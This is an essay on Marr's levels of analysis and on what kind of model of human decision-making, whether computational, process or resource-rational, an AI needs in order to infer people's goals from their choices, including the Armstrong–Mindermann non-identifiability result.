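# Marr's levels of analysis and the level at which an aligned AI must model people

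## Marr's three levels and the problem of inferring goals

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways of describing a system that processes information, such as a brain or a computer. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why, but not how. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to solve the problem. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as neurons or transistors. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the scheme in the 1970s, and cognitive scientists still use it to sort their theories.

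Marr's scheme is relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, because many alignment methods infer what people want from their choices or from their judgements of the AI's answers. To do this, an AI needs some description of how wants lead to choices. The description may cover only the problem the person is solving, such as getting the drink they like better. Or it may include a process model, which describes the steps a person takes to reach a decision and the limits of time, memory and attention that shape those steps. Researchers disagree about how much of this an AI needs.

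### The cash register

Marr's levels grew out of work on the fly's visual system by Tomaso Poggio and the biologist Werner Reichardt, who had distinguished the levels of cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. Poggio recalls in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) that he and Marr discussed the levels at length in the spring of 1976, and that Marr insisted on replacing the level of behaviour with a level of computation. This change matters for inferring goals because a computational description includes what the behaviour is for, while a record of behaviour lists only what an animal or a person did in which situation. An AI that starts from such a record has to work out the purpose itself.

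The original scheme had four levels: the computation, the algorithm, the particular mechanisms on which the algorithm runs, and the hardware. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, called these levels "nearly independent". Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, illustrated them with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will compute it with a serial procedure, the Fast Fourier Transform, while an engineer with a laser and photographic plates will compute the same thing with a parallel optical procedure. Marr thought the top level, the computation, was the most important of the four and the most neglected.

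In Marr's book *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982, mechanism and hardware form a single level. His main illustration is a supermarket cash register. The register performs addition, and it should add rather than multiply because of what shoppers think is fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it should end up having spent nothing. Together these conditions define addition, so they determine what the register has to do. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe the example as a match between our expectations about shopping and the axioms of arithmetic.

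None of this determines how the register adds. It might store prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when the sum passes nine, or it might store them in binary. That choice belongs to the algorithmic level. It doesn't determine the hardware, since metal wheels, transistors, or a child with a pencil can all carry out the same column-by-column procedure. The levels constrain each other a little, because some hardware suits some algorithms better, but Marr considered the coupling loose.

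Someone who sees only prices and totals therefore learns almost nothing about the insides of a register that always gives the right total. Mistakes are more informative. If a machine reports 75 for 47 plus 38, it has probably dropped the carried digit, which suggests that it adds in decimal columns. Marr noted in *Vision* that different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits, and Ku and colleagues likewise treat departures from the ideal solution as a sign that behaviour needs explaining at another level. Mistakes are easy to recognise in a cash register because everyone knows the right total. An AI modelling a person is still trying to infer the person's goals, so it cannot tell a mistake from an unusual preference until it has assumed something about one of them.

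The meaning of "computational level" has changed somewhat since Marr. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, observes that cognitive scientists routinely take it to mean the *optimal* mapping from inputs to outputs, given some assumptions about the task. The two meanings coincide for a working cash register but not for a person, because "this person is trying to eat healthily" and "this person does whatever best serves eating healthily" are different claims, and only the second predicts what the person will eat for lunch.

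### Reward functions, policies and planners

Marr's levels can be distinguished exactly in machine learning. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies them to DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, DQN chooses actions that maximise its score. At the algorithmic level, it uses Q-learning, a procedure that estimates the future score each action will bring and corrects the estimate from experience. At the implementational level, it is a neural network and the software around it. The designers of such a program know what it should maximise because they chose it, but nobody has a comparable specification for a person.

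Three terms describe what is missing. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and it represents what a person wants. A policy is the full map from situations to the person's actions. A planner is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including all the person's biases and limits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation as

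p(R) = π,

where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. An observer sees actions, which are samples of π. Both p and R are hidden. A process model, in these terms, is a planner with its steps spelled out.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and made it tractable by assuming the behaviour is optimal. That assumption fixes the planner, which always picks the best action, and leaves only the reward function to infer. Even then, more than one reward function can fit the behaviour. For example, a function that gives every outcome the same reward fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Identifiability is the question of whether any amount of the available kind of data could single out one reward function.

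Armstrong and Mindermann give the usual reasons for inferring a person's reward function instead of imitating the person. A reward function is more useful when the machine has to do better than people, work in a new environment, or be open to human interpretation. A machine that copies a person's policy also copies the mistakes in it. The planner matters so much because an AI that attributes a mistake to the reward function rather than the planner will pursue the mistake as a goal, and more competently than the person did.

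Psychologists came to nearly the same mathematics from a different direction, by asking how people read each other's intentions. The answer that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed is inverse planning: inferring goals, beliefs or biases by Bayesian reasoning backwards through a model of how a person plans. For goals, the rule is

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

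The last term is how plausible the goal was before the observer saw anything. The middle term is how likely the actions would be if the person had that goal, which depends on the planner. Two observers who agree about everything except the planner can therefore infer different goals from the same actions.

### Noisy rationality

People do not always take the best option, so strict optimality fails on the first slip. The common repair is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random errors. In symbols,

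P(action) ∝ exp(β × value).

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that choice is completely random when β = 0, and that the person comes closer to always choosing the best option as β grows without limit. With two options, only the difference in value matters. If tea is worth 1 more than coffee and β = 1, the person takes tea with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73.

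The formula is widely used in this field. Inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that behaviour is optimal "plus decision-noise", in the words of *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025). Chat assistants also depend on the formula, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this procedure, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, then train the model to score well on it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes noisy rationality as the standard model of the person in that procedure, with a fixed number, β, for how noisy the feedback is overall.

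Noisy rationality is a computational-level model of optimal choice with added noise, and β sets the amount of noise. The only fact about each option that enters the formula is its value. The formula has no term for the order in which the person noticed the options, how long they looked, or which ones they forgot, so rearranging the shelf doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Adding a third drink reduces the probabilities of tea and coffee by the same proportion, so the odds between them stay the same.

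Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several justifications for the formula, one of which derives it from an agent that must spend energy to find out which choice is best. On that derivation, the formula summarises a process, but it keeps only a single number for how noisy the process is. That number cannot represent errors that always go in the same direction regardless of value.

How much behavior an observer treats as noise depends on what else the observer's model includes. Baker and colleagues imagine a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs in the opposite direction. If the model allows her only one fixed destination, the observer can explain the turn only by a low β, which means treating her as erratic. If the model allows goals to change along the way, she may have changed her mind. If it allows errands, she may have just posted a letter.

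### Tea and coffee

A small example shows how much the planner can matter. Over four mornings, a person chooses tea three times and coffee once. The observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the reward for tea is either 1 higher or 1 lower than the reward for coffee. In this example, β = 1.

Under noisy rationality, a person who prefers tea takes it with probability 0.73 and coffee with probability 0.27. The four choices then have probability 0.73³ × 0.27, or about 0.105. For a person who prefers coffee, the same four choices have probability 0.27³ × 0.73, or about 0.014. The ratio is about 7.4 to 1 (exactly e²), so the probability that the person prefers tea rises from 0.5 to about 0.88.

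Now suppose the person, half awake, takes whichever drink they see first. Tea stood in front on the three tea mornings and coffee on the fourth. Given that arrangement, the four choices were certain whichever drink the person prefers, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and the probability stays at 0.5. The two calculations use the same data and the same candidate reward functions, and differ only in the process model.

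More data of the same kind makes the disagreement worse. After thirty teas and ten coffees, the noisily rational calculation gives odds for tea of e²⁰ to 1, or several hundred million to one, while the see-first calculation still gives even odds. If the person really does take the first drink in view, an AI that assumes noisy rationality has become almost certain that they prefer tea from evidence that reflects only how somebody stocks the shelf. This is misspecification, a mismatch between how the AI assumes the person decides and how they really decide. The AI can also make the opposite mistake, ignoring good evidence because it assumes the person took the first drink they saw when they actually chose with some care.

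The AI does not have to choose a process model in advance. Suppose it has recorded the shelf order and begins by giving the two processes equal odds. The see-first process predicted all four choices perfectly, so after four mornings its probability is about 0.94, and the probability that the person prefers tea is about 0.52. An easy further test is to put coffee in front and tea behind. A see-first person would then take coffee every time, whereas a noisily rational tea drinker would take tea on about three mornings in four. So behaviour can sometimes separate process models, but only if someone has recorded the relevant circumstance, which here is the shelf order.

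Even if the AI identified the right process, it would still not know the person's preference here. It would learn that these choices carry no information about the preference, and would have to find it out another way, such as by asking. The example also assumes that the shelf order is unrelated to the person's tastes. If they stock the shelf themselves and put their favourite in front, the order is also evidence of what they prefer.

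### Candidate answers

One position is that the computational level is enough. Marr's own argument gives this some support, since he held that an algorithm is easier to understand once one knows the problem it solves, much as feathers make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. Rational analysis applies the same strategy to the mind, predicting behaviour from the problem and the environment. There is also a practical argument for engineers. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) ask that a model of human decisions be accurate and generalise to new situations, and they suggest that the exact cognitive and neural mechanisms may matter less to an engineer than good predictions do. In the tea case, a defender of this position would say that shelves vary, and that the effect of position averages out over enough kitchens. Ho and Griffiths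 do not think that assuming plain rationality meets their requirements. They call the assumption false, but also note that long lists of specific biases generalise badly.

Others hold that the AI needs a process model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that noise cannot explain people's systematic departures from optimal choice, such as their sensitivity to how a question is framed. They recommend models based on resource rationality, the hypothesis that people make the best use of limited time and mental capacity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such model, by Hoiles and colleagues, in which the person incurs a penalty for acquiring information, and the analyst estimates that penalty together with the reward function. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues consider a person who is still learning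 what works, and whose early choices are therefore poor guides to what they want. They prove guarantees for some methods in that setting and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

A simpler remedy is to keep the formula and change β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes lowering β wherever a bias is likely to have distorted a judgement, so that the judgement counts for less. In the tea example, setting β to 0 on mornings when only the front drink was visible brings the answer back to 0.5, the same as in the see-first model. This discounts suspect choices but doesn't correct them. Where the direction of a bias is known, a process model could in principle correct for it by estimating what the person would have chosen without the bias.

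A third position is that neither kind of description is enough without normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about a person's values or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. If a person tends to take the drink they like *less*, with the same noise as before, the four mornings give a probability of about 0.12 that this person prefers tea. Almost everyone would dismiss that planner as absurd, but the recorded drinks don't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general result of this kind and conclude that any method must build in some assumptions about the planner or the reward function. They add that people evidently share such assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Someone who holds this position can still think that an AI needs a process model, but not that the model will be sufficient.

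Brain data, which come from the implementational level, could help the AI choose between the two planners in the example. A recording that showed whether the person compared the two drinks or stopped at the first would help even if the AI had no record of the shelf. Love describes research that uses brain measurements to choose between competing algorithmic models, on the assumption that a good account should be consistent across levels. He is less hopeful about brain data on their own. He argues that even with a scanner that captured the state of every neuron at every moment, people would still need a theory of what the activity does before they could use the data to teach a class or treat depression. Reading a reward function from a brain would be difficult for the same reason, because the observer would have to decide which signal represents what the person wants rather than what they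 expect or happen to be looking at.

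## Why cognitive scientists disagree about the right level

Love's argument about the brain scanner resembles Marr's argument about feathers, but Love and Marr disagree about where to look for a theory of what the parts do. Marr would start with the problem the system solves, and Love with the steps it takes to solve it. Each starting point leaves open a question that matters for inferring goals. Starting with the problem requires guessing how well people solve it, while starting with the steps requires choosing among a huge number of possible procedures.

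### Rational analysis

A strong argument for beginning with the problem is that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, therefore describe inferring mechanisms from limited data as an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data alone do not settle the answer. The American psychologist John Anderson went further, writing in a 1991 passage quoted by Love that "all mechanistic proposals which implement the same rational prescription are the same". If so, a psychologist who knows the rational prescription loses little by ignoring the mechanism.

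Anderson also noticed an assumption in Marr's approach: the ideal solution to a problem reveals something about the mind only if the mind solves that problem well. In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990) he made the assumption explicit, as the principle that cognition always works to make behaviour as well adapted as possible. He built a method on it, which he called rational analysis. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, list its six steps:

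1. Specify precisely what the goals of the cognitive system are.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about computational limitations.
4. Derive the optimal behaviour from steps 1 to 3.
5. Check the predictions against published experiments.
6. If the predictions are off, repeat.

Anderson and Robert Milson applied this method to memory. They assumed that the goal of memory is to supply information when a person needs it. In the environment, how likely someone is to need a fact again depends on how often, how recently and in what pattern they needed it before. The only limitation they assumed was that searching memory takes effort. An optimal memory would then make the facts most likely to be needed the easiest to retrieve, and would stop searching once the expected benefit no longer justified the effort. This model correctly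 predicted how frequency, recency and the spacing of practice affect the speed and accuracy of recall. On this account, some forgetting is sensible rather than a defect.

Rational analysis can also change what counts as a mistake. In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, showing for example A, K, 4 and 7. They choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Logic requires the A and the 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, but many people choose the A and the 4. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that people treat the task as a search for informative evidence. In most everyday rules both properties are rare, and turning over the card that corresponds to the 4 is then more informative than turning over the one for the 7. An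 observer who judged people only by logic would record a mistake even though they had solved a different problem.

The assumption that minds are well adapted has uneven support. Lieder and Griffiths cite findings of near-optimal performance under natural conditions in perception, movement and statistical learning. They also cite decades of experiments in which people's judgements and decisions systematically violate logic, probability theory and expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. Alignment methods learn mostly from judgements and decisions, so they rely on the assumption mainly in the areas where its support is weakest.

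### Objections and replies

By the 2000s, much rational analysis used Bayesian models, which treat learning and judgement as combining prior expectations with new data according to the rules of probability. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love (2011) criticised the Bayesian research that tried to explain behaviour from rational principles alone. They compared it with behaviourism, an earlier school of psychology that described behaviour without reference to mental processes.

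Critics' main complaint is that the computational level constrains theories too little. A theorist who considers only the environment and the best response to it discards evidence from physiology, brain imaging, reaction times, known biases and much of child development. That leaves only the behaviour, which the theorist can fit by adjusting both the goal in step 1 and the environment in step 2. Love concludes that theorists often assume rationality when they should test it. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps also include no rule for when to stop revising.

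This freedom is especially risky when the purpose is to find out what someone wants. Suppose a person pays for a gym all year and never goes. If an analyst assumed the goal was fitness, the prediction would fail at step 5. At step 6 the analyst could decide that the person wanted to feel like a member, which would make the behaviour rational and the model fit. In psychology this revision produces a weak theory, but an AI that made it might renew a membership the person may not want.

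Love objects to the obvious repair, which is to say that people are as rational as their limited capacity allows, because people also fall short for reasons unrelated to capacity. In some learning and decision tasks, having more capacity or thinking harder makes performance worse. In others, people differ mainly in cognitive style (how they approach a problem) rather than in how much they can process. He adds that a modeller who relies on a capacity limit can explain differences between people only by how much capacity they have. The differences between a child, an old person and a patient with a brain injury are unlikely to lie on a single scale from poor to good approximations of the rational answer.

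Process models face their own version of the first objection. Exemplar models of how people learn categories assume that a person stores individual examples and compares new items with them, while prototype models assume that the person stores something like an average. Psychologists have argued about the two for decades, and Love himself reports that both fit people's choices very well in a classic experiment. He answers the objection by using further evidence, such as brain data, which can contradict a process model but not a purely computational one.

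Other Bayesian modellers replied that process modellers harm their own work when they neglect the computational level. In 2008 Sakamoto, Jones and Love had compared mechanistic models of category learning with a model they called rational. The Bayesian modellers objected that this model misdescribed the problem because it was unsuited to learning about something that changes over time. A sensible learner can look defective when compared with the wrong ideal, so even researchers who care mainly about mechanisms have to describe the problem correctly.

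Cognitive scientists disagree partly about how to interpret Bayesian models. Realists think the models describe something the brain does, while instrumentalists treat them as useful tools for organising and predicting behaviour. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) uses language models to rate passages from the Bayesian literature on a separate scale for each attitude. One of its example passages treats uncertainty as something the brain computes with, and another stresses the gap between normative descriptions and biology. To predict choices, an instrumentalist can say that people act as if they maximised some reward without claiming that anyone wants it. But an AI that pursues that reward on a person's behalf is treating it as what the person really wants.

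### Levels in between

Griffiths and colleagues accept that a theory of the mind must deal with limited resources, but they think Anderson's third step mixes two levels because it treats limits of memory and time as part of the problem a person faces. They would first describe the ideal solution without limits, then add the limits in layers, from crude to realistic. They call each layer an abstract computational architecture, which is a set of basic mental operations and the resources each one uses. It models thinking the way a Turing machine models a computer, without describing the neurons.

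A rational process model is one way to fill the gap between the levels. Statisticians often have to approximate an ideal calculation that they cannot carry out, and the proposal is that people use similar approximations. An ideal learner sorting objects into groups would weigh every possible grouping, but Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done?* that there are more than 100,000 ways to group just ten objects. Anderson's own model of categorisation instead took the objects one at a time and kept a single grouping throughout.

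Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro tried other approximations, including a particle filter, which keeps several candidate groupings, updates them as each object arrives, and tends to drop those that fit badly. With many candidates, the result is close to the ideal. With only a few, the first objects have too much influence, because the learner may already have dropped a grouping that later objects would have supported. The model therefore predicts that the order of examples will affect what people learn, and experimenters can compare its order effects with those people show.

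Exemplar models fit the same scheme. Shi and colleagues showed that comparing a new item with remembered examples can be a form of importance sampling, a standard method for approximating Bayesian calculations. The process these models describe may therefore be one way of carrying out Bayesian inference, even though it looked like a rival to the Bayesian account.

Griffiths and colleagues concede that these models are rational only in a weak sense. The procedures approach the ideal as the number of samples grows, but the theory does not specify how many samples a sensible person should draw.

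### Resource-rational analysis

Resource-rational analysis supplies this missing part by identifying the best procedure a limited mind could use. The analyst first describes the problem and its optimal solution, as Marr would. Next, the analyst proposes a family of procedures that approximate the solution, built from basic operations that each use a stated amount of resources. The analyst then works out which procedure best balances accuracy against resource use. Finally, the analyst compares that procedure's predictions with what people do, and either revises the assumptions or moves down a level to ask how people perform the basic operations.

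The third step needs a measure of how much a piece of thinking is worth. Griffiths and colleagues use the value of computation, which one can write as

VOC(c) = E[ maxₐ E[ Q(S, a) | B ] | c ] − cost(c).

Here c is a sequence of mental operations, such as imagining three ways that a journey might go, and B is what the person believes afterwards. Q(S, a) is the total reward, now and later, that the person can expect from taking action a when the world is in state S. The person is uncertain about both Q and S. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

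- E[ Q(S, a) | B ] is how good action a looks to someone with beliefs B.
- maxₐ means that the person takes the action that looks best.
- The outer average, E[ … | c ], runs over all the beliefs that the thinking might lead to, since nobody knows beforehand how a line of thought will end.
- cost(c) is the time and energy that the thinking uses up.

The resource-rational procedure is the c with the highest value. Under the formula, thinking is worthwhile only when it might change the decision. If every belief that c could produce favours the same action, the first term is no larger than it would be without thinking, and the person has used resources for nothing. If thinking used no resources, the formula would reduce to the ordinary computational-level ideal.

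The person's wants enter the formula through Q, so an observer who infers them from choices has to separate them from costs. Resource rationality has some appeal as a solution to unidentifiable goals because it narrows down the possible planners, but it requires the observer to estimate the costs too.

### Choosing by imagined samples

Suppose a driver must choose between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. Given everything the driver knows about the traffic, the bridge is faster with probability 0.7. Taking the faster route is worth 1 and the slower route 0. The driver has no direct access to this probability but can imagine how the traffic might turn out, and each imagined journey favours the bridge with probability 0.7. The driver imagines an odd number of journeys and takes the route that most of them favour.

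With one imagined journey, the driver picks the bridge 70% of the time and picks the faster route with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With three, the majority favours the bridge with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and the driver is right with probability 0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.216, or about 0.61. Imagining more journeys can't raise this probability above 0.70, because the traffic itself is uncertain. Subtracting 0.02 for each imagined journey gives the following results.

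| Imagined journeys | Picks the bridge | Is right | Payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 50% | 50% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 0.560 |
| 3 | 78% | 61% | 0.554 |
| 5 | 84% | 63% | 0.535 |

Imagining one journey is best for any penalty between about 0.017 and 0.08. The driver will then take the tunnel on three trips out of ten, although a driver with unlimited time to think would always take the bridge.

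The driver firmly prefers the faster route and doesn't care whether it uses a bridge or a tunnel. But an observer who assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 would see odds of 7 to 3 and infer a weak preference for bridges, with the bridge worth about 0.85 more to the driver than the tunnel (the natural logarithm of 7/3). Now suppose the driver has a quiet morning, and the penalty for each imagined journey is only 0.002. The best number of journeys to imagine rises to fifteen, and the driver picks the bridge about 95% of the time. The observer's estimate more than triples, to about 2.9, although the driver's wants haven't changed. The observer could raise β to compensate, but would first have to know that the penalty for thinking had changed.

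Vul and colleagues count the time spent thinking as a loss, since it delays the next decision. Suppose that acting takes one second, a right answer pays $1 and a wrong answer costs nothing. Someone who guesses at random for 100 seconds earns $50 on average. If drawing one sample takes another second, there is time for only 50 decisions, so even perfect accuracy would earn only $50. Averaging over all probabilities from 0.5 to 1, Vul and colleagues find that when a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, one sample is best if acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. Letting the person stop early when the samples agree makes little difference.

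Some data suggest that people do decide in this way. In Goodman and colleagues' own data, the proportion of people who put an item in a category matched an ideal Bayesian learner almost perfectly. But when they reanalysed another categorisation experiment, with more than 100 participants, individual people's patterns of answers across the seven test items fitted the ideal poorly, even after allowing for random slips. Each person seemed to have adopted one rule, or a few, with the rules differing between people. A computational-level model can therefore be right about a population and wrong about most of its members, which is a problem for an assistant that has only one user.

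Mozer, Pashler and Homaei argued in 2008 that a model with two samples per person is a different kind of theory from a Bayesian one, not an approximation to it. Vul and colleagues answer that a few samples are often enough for choosing an action, even though they give a very poor estimate of the probabilities. Lieder and Griffiths cite as further support for the theory the finding that people move from matching the probabilities towards always choosing the likelier option as the money at stake increases. A resource-rational person would do that because higher stakes justify more samples. But noisy rationality also predicts the shift, since higher stakes mean larger differences in value, so the finding does not help an observer choose between the two models.

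### Is limited capacity the explanation?

Resource-rational analysis can account for some errors that noise cannot. The driver above drew perfect samples, but drawing even one perfect sample can be hard. Griffiths and colleagues describe a more realistic layer, in which a person starts from a first guess and repeatedly proposes small adjustments, accepting some and rejecting others. Stopping early saves time but leaves the estimate too close to the first guess. Psychologists call this error anchoring and had taken it as evidence of irrationality. An observer who knows the first guess can predict the direction of the error.

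The method has also led to a prediction that partly answers the worry about fitting theories after the fact. Lieder and Griffiths describe a betting game in which participants click to uncover the payoffs of several bets. Lieder and colleagues had a computer derive the resource-rational strategy for it. When the stakes are low and one outcome is much more probable than the others, the best strategy is to look only at that outcome's payoffs and take the first bet that pays enough. Nobody had described this strategy before. A follow-up experiment found that people use it for the kinds of problem where it is optimal.

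Other results are less favourable. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, but followed the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. When people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they collect more evidence than would maximise their reward. People limited only by time or capacity should not do that, so the result fits Love's position better.

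The two sides interpret one result differently. Beck and colleagues argued in 2012 that noise in neurons is too small to explain how variable and suboptimal people are, and that the brain relies on approximations with systematic biases. Love cites this as a sign that noise and capacity are not the main limits on performance. Lieder and Griffiths reply that approximations are necessary because real decisions are too complex for anyone's capacity. If "capacity" covers every reason a person might need to approximate, both Love's objection and the claim he objects to become hard to state.

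Despite the name of their method, Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. A person never works out the optimal procedure in the middle of a decision. Evolution and learning have to find good strategies, and because they have limits too, Lieder and Griffiths don't expect perfection. They present resource rationality as a tool for turning assumptions into precise models, not as a finished theory of cognition. Their 2020 version of the method has five steps and a rule that allows an analyst to stop even if people's behaviour differs substantially from the predictions, provided that the analyst has made a reasonable attempt to model the limits accurately.

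The stopping rule partly answers Jones and Love's criticism, because an analyst can now conclude that people are *not* making the best use of their resources. But the analyst still has freedom to adjust the model. Anderson's method allowed revisions to the goal and the environment, and this one also allows revisions to the mental operations, the resources they require and, in some versions, the simplified picture of the task that a person plans with. An analyst who sets the resource requirements after seeing people's choices can justify almost any choice. Measuring those requirements separately, such as the time it takes to imagine one outcome, would make the test much stricter.

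The answer affects how an AI should respond to a person's mistake. If the driver takes the tunnel for lack of time to think, the AI can work out what the driver would choose with more time and recommend the bridge. If someone's errors come from a style of thinking, more time might leave the errors unchanged or make them worse, and the same extrapolation would mislead the AI about what the person would choose on reflection.

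### Neural networks and Bayesian models

Work from 2024 to 2026 has mostly treated Bayesian models and neural networks as compatible descriptions at different levels. For example, *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) places probabilistic models of the mind mainly at the computational level and adds that they can guide the search for the underlying algorithms.

Cognitive scientists can agree that a system of symbols and rules, such as a grammar, fits a person's behaviour and still disagree about what that fit shows. The person's mind may manipulate those symbols step by step, which is a claim about the algorithm. Or the rules may describe the problem the person is solving, while a mechanism more like an artificial neural network approximates the solution. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues for the second view. Modern networks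 show many of the behaviours that psychologists had taken as evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level, so those behaviours are weaker evidence than they seemed. The symbolic description is still useful because it helps explain why the network behaves as it does. The networks in question all learned from symbolic systems, including natural language, computer code and mathematics.

Researchers can also start with a complex network and look for a simpler model that explains it. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) gives the example of Zhu and Griffiths, who found that language models show some human-like biases when they judge probabilities. They linked these biases to a computational-level Bayesian model and related that model mathematically to how the language models make predictions.

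Another approach builds the Bayesian model into the network. In 2023 McCoy and Griffiths drew many practice tasks from the prior, or initial expectations, of a Bayesian model of language learning, and trained a network to learn such tasks quickly. Although the trained network contained no explicit grammar, it could learn a new formal language from as little data as the Bayesian model needed. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) uses this kind of transfer, called distillation, to predict what people do. Researchers choose the network's starting assumptions by first training it to mimic a Bayesian model. The network's flexibility then helps it avoid the Bayesian model's oversimplifications.

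Better predictions of this kind need not make goals easier to infer. A Bayesian model of action has a separate term for the goal, and an observer can look up its value. Once a network has moved away from its Bayesian starting point, it may predict better because it has learned what the person wants or because it has learned the person's mistakes, and the improvement in accuracy is the same either way.

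## What can be proved about inferring goals from behaviour

Even perfect predictions of a person's behaviour would not reveal what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this for an observer who already knows the person's entire policy and how the environment responds to every action, and so would learn nothing from watching longer. The observer still cannot tell from the policy alone which planner and reward function produced it, because any reward function could have done so when paired with a suitable planner.

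### Three explanations of eating cake

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

That planner looks contrived, but some equally bad explanations look more ordinary. Suppose a person eats cake whenever somebody offers it. Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions give three explanations that fit this behaviour perfectly.

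| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | How the planner chooses | What a helpful AI would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Offer more cake |
| Anti-rational, hates cake | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Hide the cake |
| Indifferent, acts by rote | 0 | 0 | Eats, whatever the rewards | Nothing in particular |

The explanations agree about what the person will do with every future slice, so no number of slices can separate them.

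The explanation that a person is fully rational seems harmless for a choice about cake, but it becomes absurd when applied to their whole life. It assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, so someone who leaves home too late for a train must have wanted to leave too late. An AI that accepted this explanation would never recognise a mistake it could help the person correct.

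Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, changes no choices and so does no harm. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a person who acts optimally in enough different environments. The ambiguity in the cake example remains however many environments the observer sees, because the policy specifies what the person does in every situation and all three explanations reproduce it.

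Armstrong and Mindermann also measure the possible damage, using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Regret is the reward an AI loses by not acting in the best possible way. If the AI knows nothing about the reward function, then however it acts, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. Suppose cake is worth either 1 or −1 to the person, and no cake is worth 0. An AI that always serves cake could lose 1, and so could an AI that never serves it. An AI that decides by tossing a coin has an expected loss of 0.5 in either case, and no other strategy has a smaller worst case.

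### Why simplicity does not help

An obvious way to exclude the anti-rational cake hater is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. A planner and reward function that fit the person also generate the person's policy, since one only has to run the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
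2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into any of the three explanations above. For the rote explanation, for example, one wraps the policy in a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward of 0 for everything.
3. The three bad explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be.

They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is much longer, because it has to contain facts about the person's biases that the policy does not determine. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible explanation would have to separate the effect of the digits from the person's real interest in the goods, and account for why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of length,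 so a sensible explanation only 50 bits longer than a bad one would start out about 10¹⁵ times less likely. Observing more behaviour would not change that ratio, because both explanations predict the behaviour equally well.

One objection is that goals make descriptions shorter. Saying that each hockey team wants the puck in the other team's net takes fewer words than listing the players' movements, especially once the teams change ends. The shortest program for a person's policy may therefore calculate something like goals along the way. But the rote explanation can use that same program, goals included, as its planner.

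Even if sensible explanations are short, an AI that relied on simplicity alone could not tell what a person wants from what the person most wants to avoid. Reversing the sign of every reward and making the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest takes only a few instructions, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite have almost the same length.

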